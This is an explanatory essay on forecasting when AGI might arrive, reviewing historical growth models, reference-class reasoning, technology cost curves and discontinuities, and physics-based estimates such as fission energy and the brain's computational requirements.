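The Economist's *The AI boom* notes that economic growth became sustained with steam and accelerated with electricity, and that both changes were unprecedented. A forecaster in 1750 who compared the steam engine with watermills would have missed them. Some researchers therefore compare AI with past shifts in economic growth rather than with particular machines.

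AGI can be compared with the beginnings of farming and industry. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, divides two million years of history into hunting, farming and industry. World output grew at a roughly steady rate within each period, but about a hundred times faster than in the period before. An economy that grows by 4 per cent a year doubles in about 18 years, so one that grew a hundred times faster would double in about two months. According to Hanson, the record weakly suggests that such a period might begin within a century, but it contains only two earlier transitions. Because such shifts are so rare, the same history can also support a low forecast, as it does in the phase-transitions model that Epoch AI reviewed.

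David Roodman replaced the separate periods with one continuous curve in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy. The idea behind it is a feedback loop in which a larger population has more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports a larger population. In its simplest form, the model is

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Here Y is world output, a is a constant, and B describes how much faster the economy grows as it gets larger. The growth rate is constant if B is zero and rises with output if B is positive. When B is positive, Y becomes infinite after 1/(Bg) years, where g is the current growth rate. If g is 4 per cent, that takes 50 years with B at 0.5 and 100 years with B at 0.25.

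Output cannot really become infinite, so the date only indicates when growth would become extremely fast if nothing stopped it. Roodman's full model also includes random variation. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, reports that it implies explosive growth at some point between 2043 and 2065. (Holden Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, whose researchers define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year.)

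The forecast depends heavily on B, and the evidence for B comes mostly from the distant past, because growth has been fairly stable for the last 200 years. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, objected in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the early data are too poor to estimate B. Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, for example, so modern figures are little better than guesses.

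Whether population growth sped up or slowed down can depend on a guess about how many people were alive in 5000 BC. If there were 200 million people in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, growth averaged 0.054 per cent a year between those dates. If there were 5 million people in 5000 BC, growth over the five thousand years before AD 1 averaged 0.074 per cent, so it later slowed down. If there were 20 million, it averaged 0.046 per cent, so it later sped up. With data this uncertain, growth may also have stayed slow throughout the farming era until a single break at the Industrial Revolution, which would leave forecasters no trend to extend.

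The last 200 years are a problem for the curve too, because growth should have kept accelerating but didn't. Karnofsky suggests that this pause may be a "blip" that will end when new technology restores the feedback loop. A common explanation is that families had fewer children as they grew richer, so higher output no longer led to more inventors. AI systems that do research could replace the missing inventors, since a richer economy can afford to run more of them. But then growth would accelerate again only if somebody built such AI, so the curve is not independent evidence that anyone will build it.

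Karnofsky uses the projection more modestly, to answer people who think AGI this century would be too great a break with the past. His answer requires only that growth was once far slower than it is now, which is true even if Garfinkel's objection is correct.

### The rarity of radical change

Some superforecasters start from a much broader reference class. They ask how often the world has changed radically within a few decades. Because it hardly ever has, they begin with a low probability and want strong evidence before raising it. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows that not all superforecasters expect AGI later than the experts do.

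Karnofsky tried to quantify this starting point while defending the claim that this may be the most important century in history, largely because of AI. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any given century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

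He thinks these figures are too low, because for most of human existence there were few people and hardly any technical progress. He suggests a 10 per cent chance that people will launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 100 centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the decisive one. The starting probability can therefore vary by a factor of ten thousand before anyone considers evidence about AI. Even the highest figure is far below Karnofsky's own estimate of 15 to 30 per cent, and he accepts that he has to make up the difference with other evidence.

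Historical events can also form the reference class for AGI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) lists seven that came close to a "singularity", a break so sharp that existing laws and institutions stop working: writing, printing, the Black Death, the Columbian Exchange of crops and diseases after 1492, the Industrial Revolution, nuclear weapons and the internet. Makrehchi argues that societies eventually adapted to each of them. But seven cases are too few to show that an exception is very unlikely. If AI were exchangeable with them, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 9 chance that it will be the first true singularity.

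Others compare AGI forecasts with earlier AI forecasts and expect the new ones to fail too, because AI has always been said to be "just around the corner". Karnofsky doubts this history. A review for Open Philanthropy found that enthusiasm for human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed it as a medium-term possibility after that. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. If the review is right, there was one wave of failed forecasts of human-level AI rather than a long series, which is weak evidence about the next forecast.

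### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disagreements have more to do with the philosophy of history than with AI. They distinguish "transformationalists", who believe that continued work on AI will profoundly change society, from "skeptics". They think the two sides disagree about whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether innovation will speed up, stay steady or stagnate. In their view, science cannot prove any of the answers, so expertise in AI does not settle the dispute.

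Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, have long disagreed about the shape of technological progress. Kurzweil accepts that each technology improves quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve. He believes that the next technology then begins a steeper curve, so progress as a whole remains exponential. Modis thinks that progress as a whole is also an S-curve and that we are near its middle. The two curves look much alike until the S-curve starts to flatten, so both men can cite the same history to support their views.

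Both approaches have produced bad forecasts. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams derived a law of acceleration from the rate at which coal output doubled, and extended it to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble a vertical line by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 per cent of the population. Internet use in the United States has since reached about 92 per cent.

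But these failed predictions by Adams and Modis also weaken Fisher and Severini's claim that the questions are beyond proof. Fisher and Severini themselves cite measurements that bear on whether innovation is speeding up. One study they discuss found that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which counts against Kurzweil.

They also go too far in saying that anyone who expects AGI soon must argue that the historical process stays much the same over the long term and that technology will continue to progress exponentially. Kurzweil needs both claims, but a forecaster who relies on recent measurements of AI systems does not need a theory of all history. The question about biology also matters less when AGI is defined by the tasks it can do. If a machine drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, an employer can use it whether or not it truly understands them. Their diagnosis fits the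 debate over long-run growth better than it fits AGI forecasts in general.

### Analogies under another name

People often describe all these comparisons as taking the "outside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, asked them to stop using the term in *Taboo “Outside View”* (Kokotajlo, 2021). Someone had told him that the outside view is the only way to understand an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI's abilities) because nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if there had been many earlier takeoffs.

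The term "outside view" originally meant forecasting from the base rate in a reference class. Kokotajlo found that people had also come to use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for bias by intuition, and distrusting ideas that sound like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. His lists of things people called the outside view and the inside view both included Cotra's biological anchors model.

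Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people trust the weaker methods because of evidence for the stronger one. Research on forecasting supports the use of reference classes, but it does not show that a hunch about strange ideas is reliable. After a correction from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo added that a reference class also has to meet a much higher standard than an analogy, with more cases that resemble each other more closely. He gave Davidson's four classes as an example of people actually using reference classes.

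By that standard, the electricity comparison is an analogy, because it relies on a handful of technologies. Roodman's curve is a trend extrapolation. A forecast that starts from the rarity of radical change could count as reference-class forecasting if someone listed the cases and showed that they resembled AGI. Without such a list, it rests on intuition.

Readers disagreed about whether to give up the term "outside view". One reviewer found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful and objected that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", yet nobody proposes abandoning them. Another kept using "outside view" for reasoning from patterns and "inside view" for reasoning from causes, but agreed that the term "outside view" made Hanson's argument sound stronger than it was. Kokotajlo stood by his original advice but called a milder version sensible, in which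 people who use the term say what they mean by it. The milder version is enough to prevent the borrowing he complained about.

### Rules for choosing a class

Fixing the reference class in advance guards against cherry-picking, but it works less well for famous cases, because anyone who chooses electricity already knows that it spread slowly. Two honest forecasters can also choose different classes in advance.

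Another rule is to require many close cases, but the closer the cases must be, the fewer there are. A class that includes every invention is large, but most of its members, such as the zip fastener, have little in common with AGI. General-purpose technologies are closer, but there are only a few of them. The class of AGIs would be the closest, but it has no members. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. His rule does not settle Venn's example, because there are good figures for both English people and people with tuberculosis, and neither class is narrower than the other.

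In *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003), the philosopher John Norton argues that inductions are good because of facts about their subject, not because they follow a general rule. If a few samples of the element bismuth melt at 271 °C, a chemist can conclude that all bismuth does, because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties. An argument of the same form fails for a few samples of wax that melt at 91 °C, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. Melting a hundred more pieces of the same candle would not strengthen the conclusion about all wax.

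On this view, a forecaster who compares AGI with a past technology has to say which fact makes that technology a guide to AGI.

### What would make electricity a good guide

One could infer that AGI will take decades to transform the economy because electricity did. Under Norton's test, the strength of this inference depends on why electricity took so long. If manufacturers were slow because they had to reorganise their work around electric motors, the inference holds to the extent that AGI would require a similar reorganisation and people would carry it out no faster.

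Several facts about AI support this. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI system cannot learn it by reading. Systems that do well in tests can fail in use. *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a tool that, in hospitals, missed two thirds of cases of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Laws and institutions can hold back even technology that everybody wants. The guide points out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century equipment, despite the obvious cost.

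The inference from electric motors to AGI could also fail for other reasons. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but *Lab vs. Life* suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job that people have not restructured. The difference is greater with AGI, which by definition can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, including planning a new layout, writing procedures and training staff. New firms could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take business from firms that were slow to change.

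Another difference is that people can use a new AI model on the computers and phones they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the guide that this instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they maintain that the hard part is changing how people work.

AI could also have large effects before most firms adopt it, because a few companies could use it to speed up AI research. Electricity, by contrast, raised productivity only after thousands of factories had changed. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better AI would still face external limits, such as regulation and the need for experiments on people. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

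Two of Makrehchi's proposed tests would help detect such differences. One is whether AI systems materially improve their own training or deployment without human oversight. The other is whether labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years or are overwhelmed within months.

Electricity is therefore a better comparison for AI that needs people to arrange the work around it than for AGI. Even AGI would have to wait for builders, regulators and customers, but it could do much of the planning that once took managers decades. To estimate the remaining delay, a forecaster would need to know how much of electricity's half-century delay came from working out how to use the motors, and how much came from waiting for old buildings and steam engines to wear out.

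## How reliably technologies have followed their past trends

The comparison with electricity draws on a handful of technologies. To find out how often trends continue, some researchers have instead collected price records for dozens of technologies, from transistors to beer. They pick a year in a record, extend the trend using only the data up to that year, and compare the result with what happened. This method, called *hindcasting*, measures how far prices strayed from past trends, but it can't prove that the next trend will hold.

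### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip, but researchers also use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

y = Be^(−mt)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, B is the starting cost and m is the rate of decline.

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed a different rule, based on the cost of building aircraft. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

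y = Bx^(−w)

Here x is that total, and w describes how strongly cost responds to it. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. In Moore's law, progress depends only on time.

Suppose solar panels get about 10 per cent cheaper each year while total production doubles every three years. Moore's law and Wright's law then both give a price fall of about a quarter over three years. If production starts doubling every 18 months, Wright's law gives the same fall in 18 months, but Moore's law gives a fall of only about 14 per cent over that period. Davidson faced a similar choice between counting attempts at AGI in calendar years and in researcher-years. A boom in investment should bring AGI closer if progress depends on effort, but not if it depends on time alone.

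In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested both laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. They fitted each formula to the data before a given year, forecast every later year in the record, and repeated this for other starting years. With three rival formulas included, this produced 37,745 forecast errors. They also tried a formula that combined Moore's law with Wright's, but dropped it because it fitted the past well and forecast badly, a common problem when a formula has too many adjustable parameters.

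Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. On the error curve that Nagy and colleagues fitted, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and almost 3 after twenty. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

The two laws performed similarly because production of nearly every technology grew exponentially. If total production grows at a steady rate g, the two formulas give the same cost curve, with w equal to m/g. The records therefore can't show whether time or production drives progress. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly better. When one law gave a large error, the other usually gave an error of similar size in the same direction.

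Nagy and colleagues warn that Moore's law may hold only over short periods, because information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long ones. Someone who extends a steady exponential rate for several decades can therefore underestimate progress as well as overestimate it.

### How errors grow with the length of a forecast

A single forecast line does not show how wrong the forecast might be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large forecast errors should be and checked the result against actual prices.

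They treat cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log p(t) = log p(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The drift μ is negative if the technology is getting cheaper. The shocks n have standard deviation K, which measures their typical size. Each year starts from the actual cost of the year before, so a shock that raises the cost in one year raises the whole future path. In a model with a fixed trend line, the cost would return to the line.

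A forecast for τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes in cost, can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, and τ of them add τK² to the expected squared error. The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from a short record. The average of m yearly changes has a squared error of K²/m, and projecting it τ years ahead multiplies that by τ². The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

With ten years of data and a ten-year forecast, the expression in brackets is 10 + 100/10, or 20. The typical error is therefore √20, or about 4.5, times the size of one year's shock.

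| Yearly changes in the record | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 15 | 40 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | 20 |

The bottom row shows that forecasts would have substantial error even if the past rate were known exactly. When the record is short, most of the error in long-range forecasts comes from uncertainty about that rate.

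If a product costs $1 today and its price behaves like that of solar panels, with a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15, the central forecast for ten years from now is 37 cents. The typical error in the logarithm of the price is 4.5 × 0.15, or 0.67, which is a factor of about 2. The price therefore has roughly a two in three chance of being between 19 and 72 cents.

This range is too narrow for real technologies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond found that squared errors were about twice as large as the basic formula implies. When they allowed for these runs, the formula matched the errors well. In the example, their correction widens the range to between 15 and 90 cents and leaves about a 13 per cent chance that the price will not fall.

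"How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" tested a model that extrapolates past trends on 53 technologies. It made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each based on only the five latest yearly changes. The errors grew with time much as the model implied. Longer records gave better forecasts, which suggests that rates of improvement were fairly stable. Some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. In forecasts of more than 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend, although few records were long enough to test this.

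Technologies that improved faster also improved more erratically. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology with a drift of −0.5 has yearly shocks about four times as large as one with a drift of −0.1. But it also improves five times as fast, so a forecast of when it will reach a given level is about as likely to be off by a given number of years. Speed alone is therefore no reason to distrust a trend when forecasting a date.

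Farmer and Lafond assume that all technologies follow the same kind of random process, which they call a "bold assumption". In de Finetti's terms, they treat technologies as exchangeable after allowing for each one's rate and volatility. Davidson made a similar judgement about ambitious research projects, but had not tested it when he published. Farmer and Lafond tested their assumption thousands of times, though many of the tests overlapped, and it held up well for the costs of existing products.

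### Jumps worth a century of progress

Average errors can hide a rare jump, which might matter more for AGI than all the ordinary years combined. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for such jumps in 38 trends.

AI Impacts began with inventions that its researchers or other people suspected of causing a jump, and then looked for suitable data. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a tip that fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997. The group might then look up the strength of hooks, annual spending on hooks, and the number of fish one hook could catch. It left out many suggestions because it found no relevant data.

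The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose that a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine reaches 800, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the old rate depended partly on the researchers' judgment about which shape fitted the earlier data.

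*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counted 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the past rate, 39 of which were worth at least a century. In many cases the earlier record was so sparse or irregular that a jump was not surprising, so Grace picked out those that clearly departed from the past trend. Ten events caused clear jumps of a century or more.

| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of the trend |
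|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
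| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

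Some of these jumps appear on one measure but not on another, as with the yield of nuclear bombs per kilogram and per dollar. The first transatlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to transmit a 98-word message, so a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

How early the *Great Eastern* was also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. The Royal Navy's largest warships had been growing along a curve that, much like Roodman's curve for world output, would have become infinite, in this case in the late 1860s. By that curve, the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. But ships did not keep growing this way. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and by Grace's account no one built a larger ship for about forty years. This is a useful warning for people who extend an accelerating curve to the date when it becomes infinite.

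### How common such jumps are

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or about 1 per cent per decade. These jumps still accounted for an average of 14 per cent of a trend's total progress.

The frequencies AI Impacts found are probably too high for technology in general, because it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. It describes its figures as a loose upper bound. An informal post, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found a "big" discontinuity in 12 of 50 technologies. If closer study confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50, or 8 per cent, would have a large and clear discontinuity. The post suggests that even this may be too high.

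On the other hand, AI Impacts studied some trends for only part of their history, so it may have missed discontinuities. After the study, Grace thought discontinuities were more common than she had believed, though still not very common. She expects many small errors in the data but would be surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

AI Impacts found jumps equal to thousands of years of progress at past rates, while Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks. They measured different things, which helps explain the different results. Farmer and Lafond used the cost of ordinary products, but AI Impacts often used records, which a single gun or ship can break. A government may pay for one enormous gun that nobody would buy at a market price. Germany, for example, apparently built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and its small shells and poor accuracy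 made it a weak weapon.

The number of jumps also varied with what AI Impacts measured. Trends in a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The definition of AGI covers nearly all cognitive tasks and includes cost, so AGI is more like a broad measure of value than a single feature. This is some reason to expect fewer jumps on the way to AGI, although AI Impacts had very few broad measures to compare.

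AI performance improved smoothly in two cases, chess and image recognition. Between 1984 and 2018, chess programs never jumped ahead by more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, a neural network that did unusually well in a 2012 image recognition contest, was only a few years ahead of the trend in that contest. But that trend covered only two years, and neither AlexNet nor the chess programs were close to being general.

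A jump may also be the start of faster progress. Grace noticed sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, someone who sees a jump in AI progress should be wary of assuming that the old rate will return.

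### The record of long-range forecasts

Scoring the forecasts that people actually made is much harder than hindcasting, which researchers can repeat with any formula. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past forecasting exercises that looked ten or more years ahead, to help Open Philanthropy decide how much to rely on such forecasts. He concluded that it is difficult to learn much of value from those exercises.

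Many old forecasts are too vague to score. If a 1970 forecast said that robots would be common in homes by 2000, a judge would have to decide whether a programmable washing machine is a robot and how many homes would make robots "common". Even when a forecast is precise, the judge might not find the figures needed to check it.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting four out of ten predictions right is a poor result for someone who was sure of all ten, but an excellent one for someone who gave each a 40 per cent chance. Muehlhauser also could not compare most of the forecasts with a simple baseline. This comparison matters because a forecast can be correct without showing skill, such as a 1970 prediction that aeroplanes would still exist in 2000. Forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, so their record may understate what careful people could do.

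These problems make any overall score hard to interpret. In 2013, Fye and colleagues reported statistical evidence that long-term technology forecasts succeeded less often than random guesses would, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict AGI decades ahead. But random guessing is an uncertain standard, because its success rate depends on how many answers are possible and how close an answer must be to count as correct.

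The same doubts apply to the usual evidence for and against long-range forecasting. Muehlhauser found that most of the arguments he had seen were purely anecdotal, such as those about the Wright brothers and flying cars.

Extending a measured trend avoids some of these problems because the forecast is a number that anyone can check. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes this as widely considered the most common statistical forecasting method. Extending a trend also leaves less room for wishful thinking. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. However, their own test of 53 technologies did not include nuclear power, so it does not show that their method would have done better.

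### Technologies missing from the record

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol and maize. This makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but they used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving. A forecaster with only part of each record would not have known which technologies would show significant improvement by the end.

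The costs of nuclear and solar power have moved in opposite directions. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. By 2013, the cost of a watt of solar capacity had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 after adjusting for inflation, while the cost of nuclear electricity had roughly doubled or tripled. In 1958, nobody had a record of prices that could have shown this would happen.

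Many other technologies never had a price record. Nagy and colleagues included a technology only if they could find at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production. Fusion power could not qualify because no power station has a ten-year record of selling fusion electricity, and neither could flying cars, because inventors built prototypes but nobody established a mass market. The studies therefore provide little evidence about how often a promising technology fails before it becomes a product.

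Companies already sell AI and measure its performance, so it is not missing in this way. But AGI doesn't exist yet, and it may require something that present systems lack. A forecaster who treats AGI as one more point on a product's cost curve assumes that it requires nothing of the kind.

People also choose which curves to remember. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Moore tracked several quantities in the 1960s, including the cost per transistor, the number of pins on a chip and the speed of its circuits. After several years, the number of transistors was found to fit a neat curve, which became Moore's law. The semiconductor industry later adopted the curve in its official plans, so it lasted partly because companies worked to meet it. Trends that nobody is organised to maintain may not last as long.

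### From a falling cost to a first appearance

A forecaster can get a date from a cost curve only if they know what cost the technology has to reach. Farmer and Lafond imagine that solar panels compete with a technology that costs a third as much and is not getting cheaper. If solar costs kept falling at their past rate, the two would cost the same after about 11 years.

Even then, the date when solar becomes cheaper than its rival is very uncertain. If the rival's price is fixed and known exactly, their formula gives solar a 10 per cent chance of being cheaper after 5 years, 50 per cent after 11 years and 78 per cent after 20 years. These figures use 33 years of solar price data.

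An uncertain target makes the date much less certain. If a forecaster knows the required cost only to within a factor of ten, the range of possible dates widens by 23 years at the rate solar panels improved, and by less than 5 at the much faster rate of transistors. Uncertainty about the target therefore matters less when progress is fast, provided that the forecaster is measuring the right thing.

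Grace's account of flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can lead to a sudden new capability. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but their speed did not affect the record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. They could do so by 1919, and the record speed roughly quadrupled at once. Grace argues that people could have foreseen the similar jump in 1957, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and a missile needs a certain minimum speed to cross an ocean.

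In both cases, people could work out the requirement before anyone met it, because they knew the width of the Atlantic and the laws of motion. To date AGI from a trend, a forecaster needs a similar requirement but can't get it from the price records of other technologies. It might be, for example, the amount of computation or the level of performance at which a system could do virtually any cognitive task.

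## Forecasting from physical limits and mechanisms

The commenter who rejected historical analogies wanted AGI forecasters to study physics instead, and gave examples from aerodynamics, atomic masses and the minimum energy of computation. Aeroplanes and nuclear bombs now exist, so we can check how much the physics would have helped to forecast them.

The lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing and C is a coefficient that depends on its shape and angle. An aeroplane stays up if L matches its weight, and its engine has to be strong enough to maintain that speed against drag. In the summer of 1901, after disappointing trials with a glider, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. That autumn the brothers tested small model wings in a homemade wind tunnel and found that the published figures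 had led them to expect too much lift. From their own measurements they worked out that they needed an engine of about eight horsepower weighing no more than about 200 pounds. They flew in December 1903.

The Wrights used the wind tunnel to work out a requirement that petrol engines could already nearly meet. But Wilbur's forecast had been wrong by 48 years, even though few people alive knew more about wings.

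### The energy in a uranium nucleus

A nucleus weighs less than its protons and neutrons would weigh separately. The missing mass m corresponds to the energy they gave off when they came together, according to Einstein's formula E = mc². Medium-weight nuclei are missing the most mass per particle, so a heavy nucleus that splits into two medium ones loses mass and releases energy.

For example, a uranium-235 nucleus can absorb a neutron and split into barium-141, krypton-92 and three neutrons. The uranium and the neutron weigh 236.053 atomic mass units and the products weigh 235.867, a difference of 0.186, or about 0.08 per cent. The products are radioactive and release more energy as they decay, bringing the total to about 0.09 per cent of the uranium's mass. Since c² is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram, the complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 yields about 8 × 10¹³ joules. A kilogram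 of TNT yields about 4.2 million joules, so the uranium releases about 20 million times as much.

The Hiroshima bomb achieved much less than this. It exploded with the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium and weighed about 4,400 kilograms.

| What one weighs | Energy per kilogram, compared with TNT |
|---|---|
| Uranium-235 that fissions completely | 20 million times |
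| All the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb | 230,000 times |
| The whole Hiroshima bomb | 3,400 times |

Less than a kilogram of the uranium fissioned, but the commenter was right that atomic masses were a far better guide to the size of the advance than the history of explosives.

Physicists had a good idea of that size decades earlier. In 1903 Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times, and perhaps a million times, as much energy as any chemical change. Francis Aston began measuring atomic masses precisely in 1919, and by 1927 he had plotted how the missing mass varies from light elements to heavy ones.

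In September 1933 Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". He knew how much energy they held, but he objected that the only known method of releasing it, firing particles at nuclei, used far more energy than it released because nearly all the particles missed.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech and thought of another method. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. If some element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the number of reactions could keep doubling. After 80 doublings, nearly a kilogram of uranium-235 would have split. But Szilard did not know which element would do this, and his experiments with beryllium and indium failed.

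Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split it, but they thought they had made new, heavier elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified barium among the products only in December 1938. Within days, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch realised that the nucleus had divided. They used known mass differences to calculate the energy released, and got about the right answer.

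Physicists in 1927 could estimate how much energy atomic nuclei held, but not how to release it or when someone would. Even in 1939, when he knew about fission, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at about 10 per cent.

Physics became more useful for predicting dates once people knew the method. In 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about a kilogram of uranium-235 might be enough for a bomb. Their estimate was far too low, but it showed that a bomb could fit in an aircraft and that the main obstacle was separating the uranium. The date then depended on how fast a government could build the factories to do this.

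The same mass measurements also showed that hydrogen loses about 0.7 per cent of its mass when it fuses into helium, which releases about eight times as much energy per kilogram as uranium fission. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington used Aston's measurements to suggest that fusion might power the Sun. The United States tested a full-scale fusion bomb in 1952, but more than a century after Eddington's suggestion, nobody operates a commercial fusion power station. A physicist in 1920 could not have predicted from the masses whether the bomb or the power station would come first.

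### The least energy a computation can use

The commenter's remaining example, the Landauer limit, concerns computers. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020) gives that minimum as kT ln 2, where T is the temperature in kelvins and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy.

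To see where the formula comes from, imagine a memory made of one gas molecule in a box with a partition down the middle. The molecule is on the left for a 0 and on the right for a 1. Erasing the bit means getting the molecule to the left whichever side it started on. One can remove the partition, let the molecule wander through the whole box, and then slowly push in a piston from the right until it confines the molecule to the left half. In a volume V, a single molecule exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from V to V/2 gives

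kT ln V − kT ln(V/2) = kT ln 2.

If the temperature stays constant, all this work leaves the box as heat. A better device could not avoid releasing this heat, because erasure halves the number of states the memory might be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much disorder as the memory loses.

At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

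Joseph Carlsmith used this ceiling in Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. He measured computing power in arithmetic operations per second. If the number of bits the brain can erase limits how much useful work it does, a computer that performs a comparable number of operations per second should be able to match it, given the right software.

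Carlsmith trusted another method more, which was to estimate the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He also scaled up from artificial systems that do some of what the retina and visual cortex do, but thought those estimates were weaker. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not enough, and gave a less than 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

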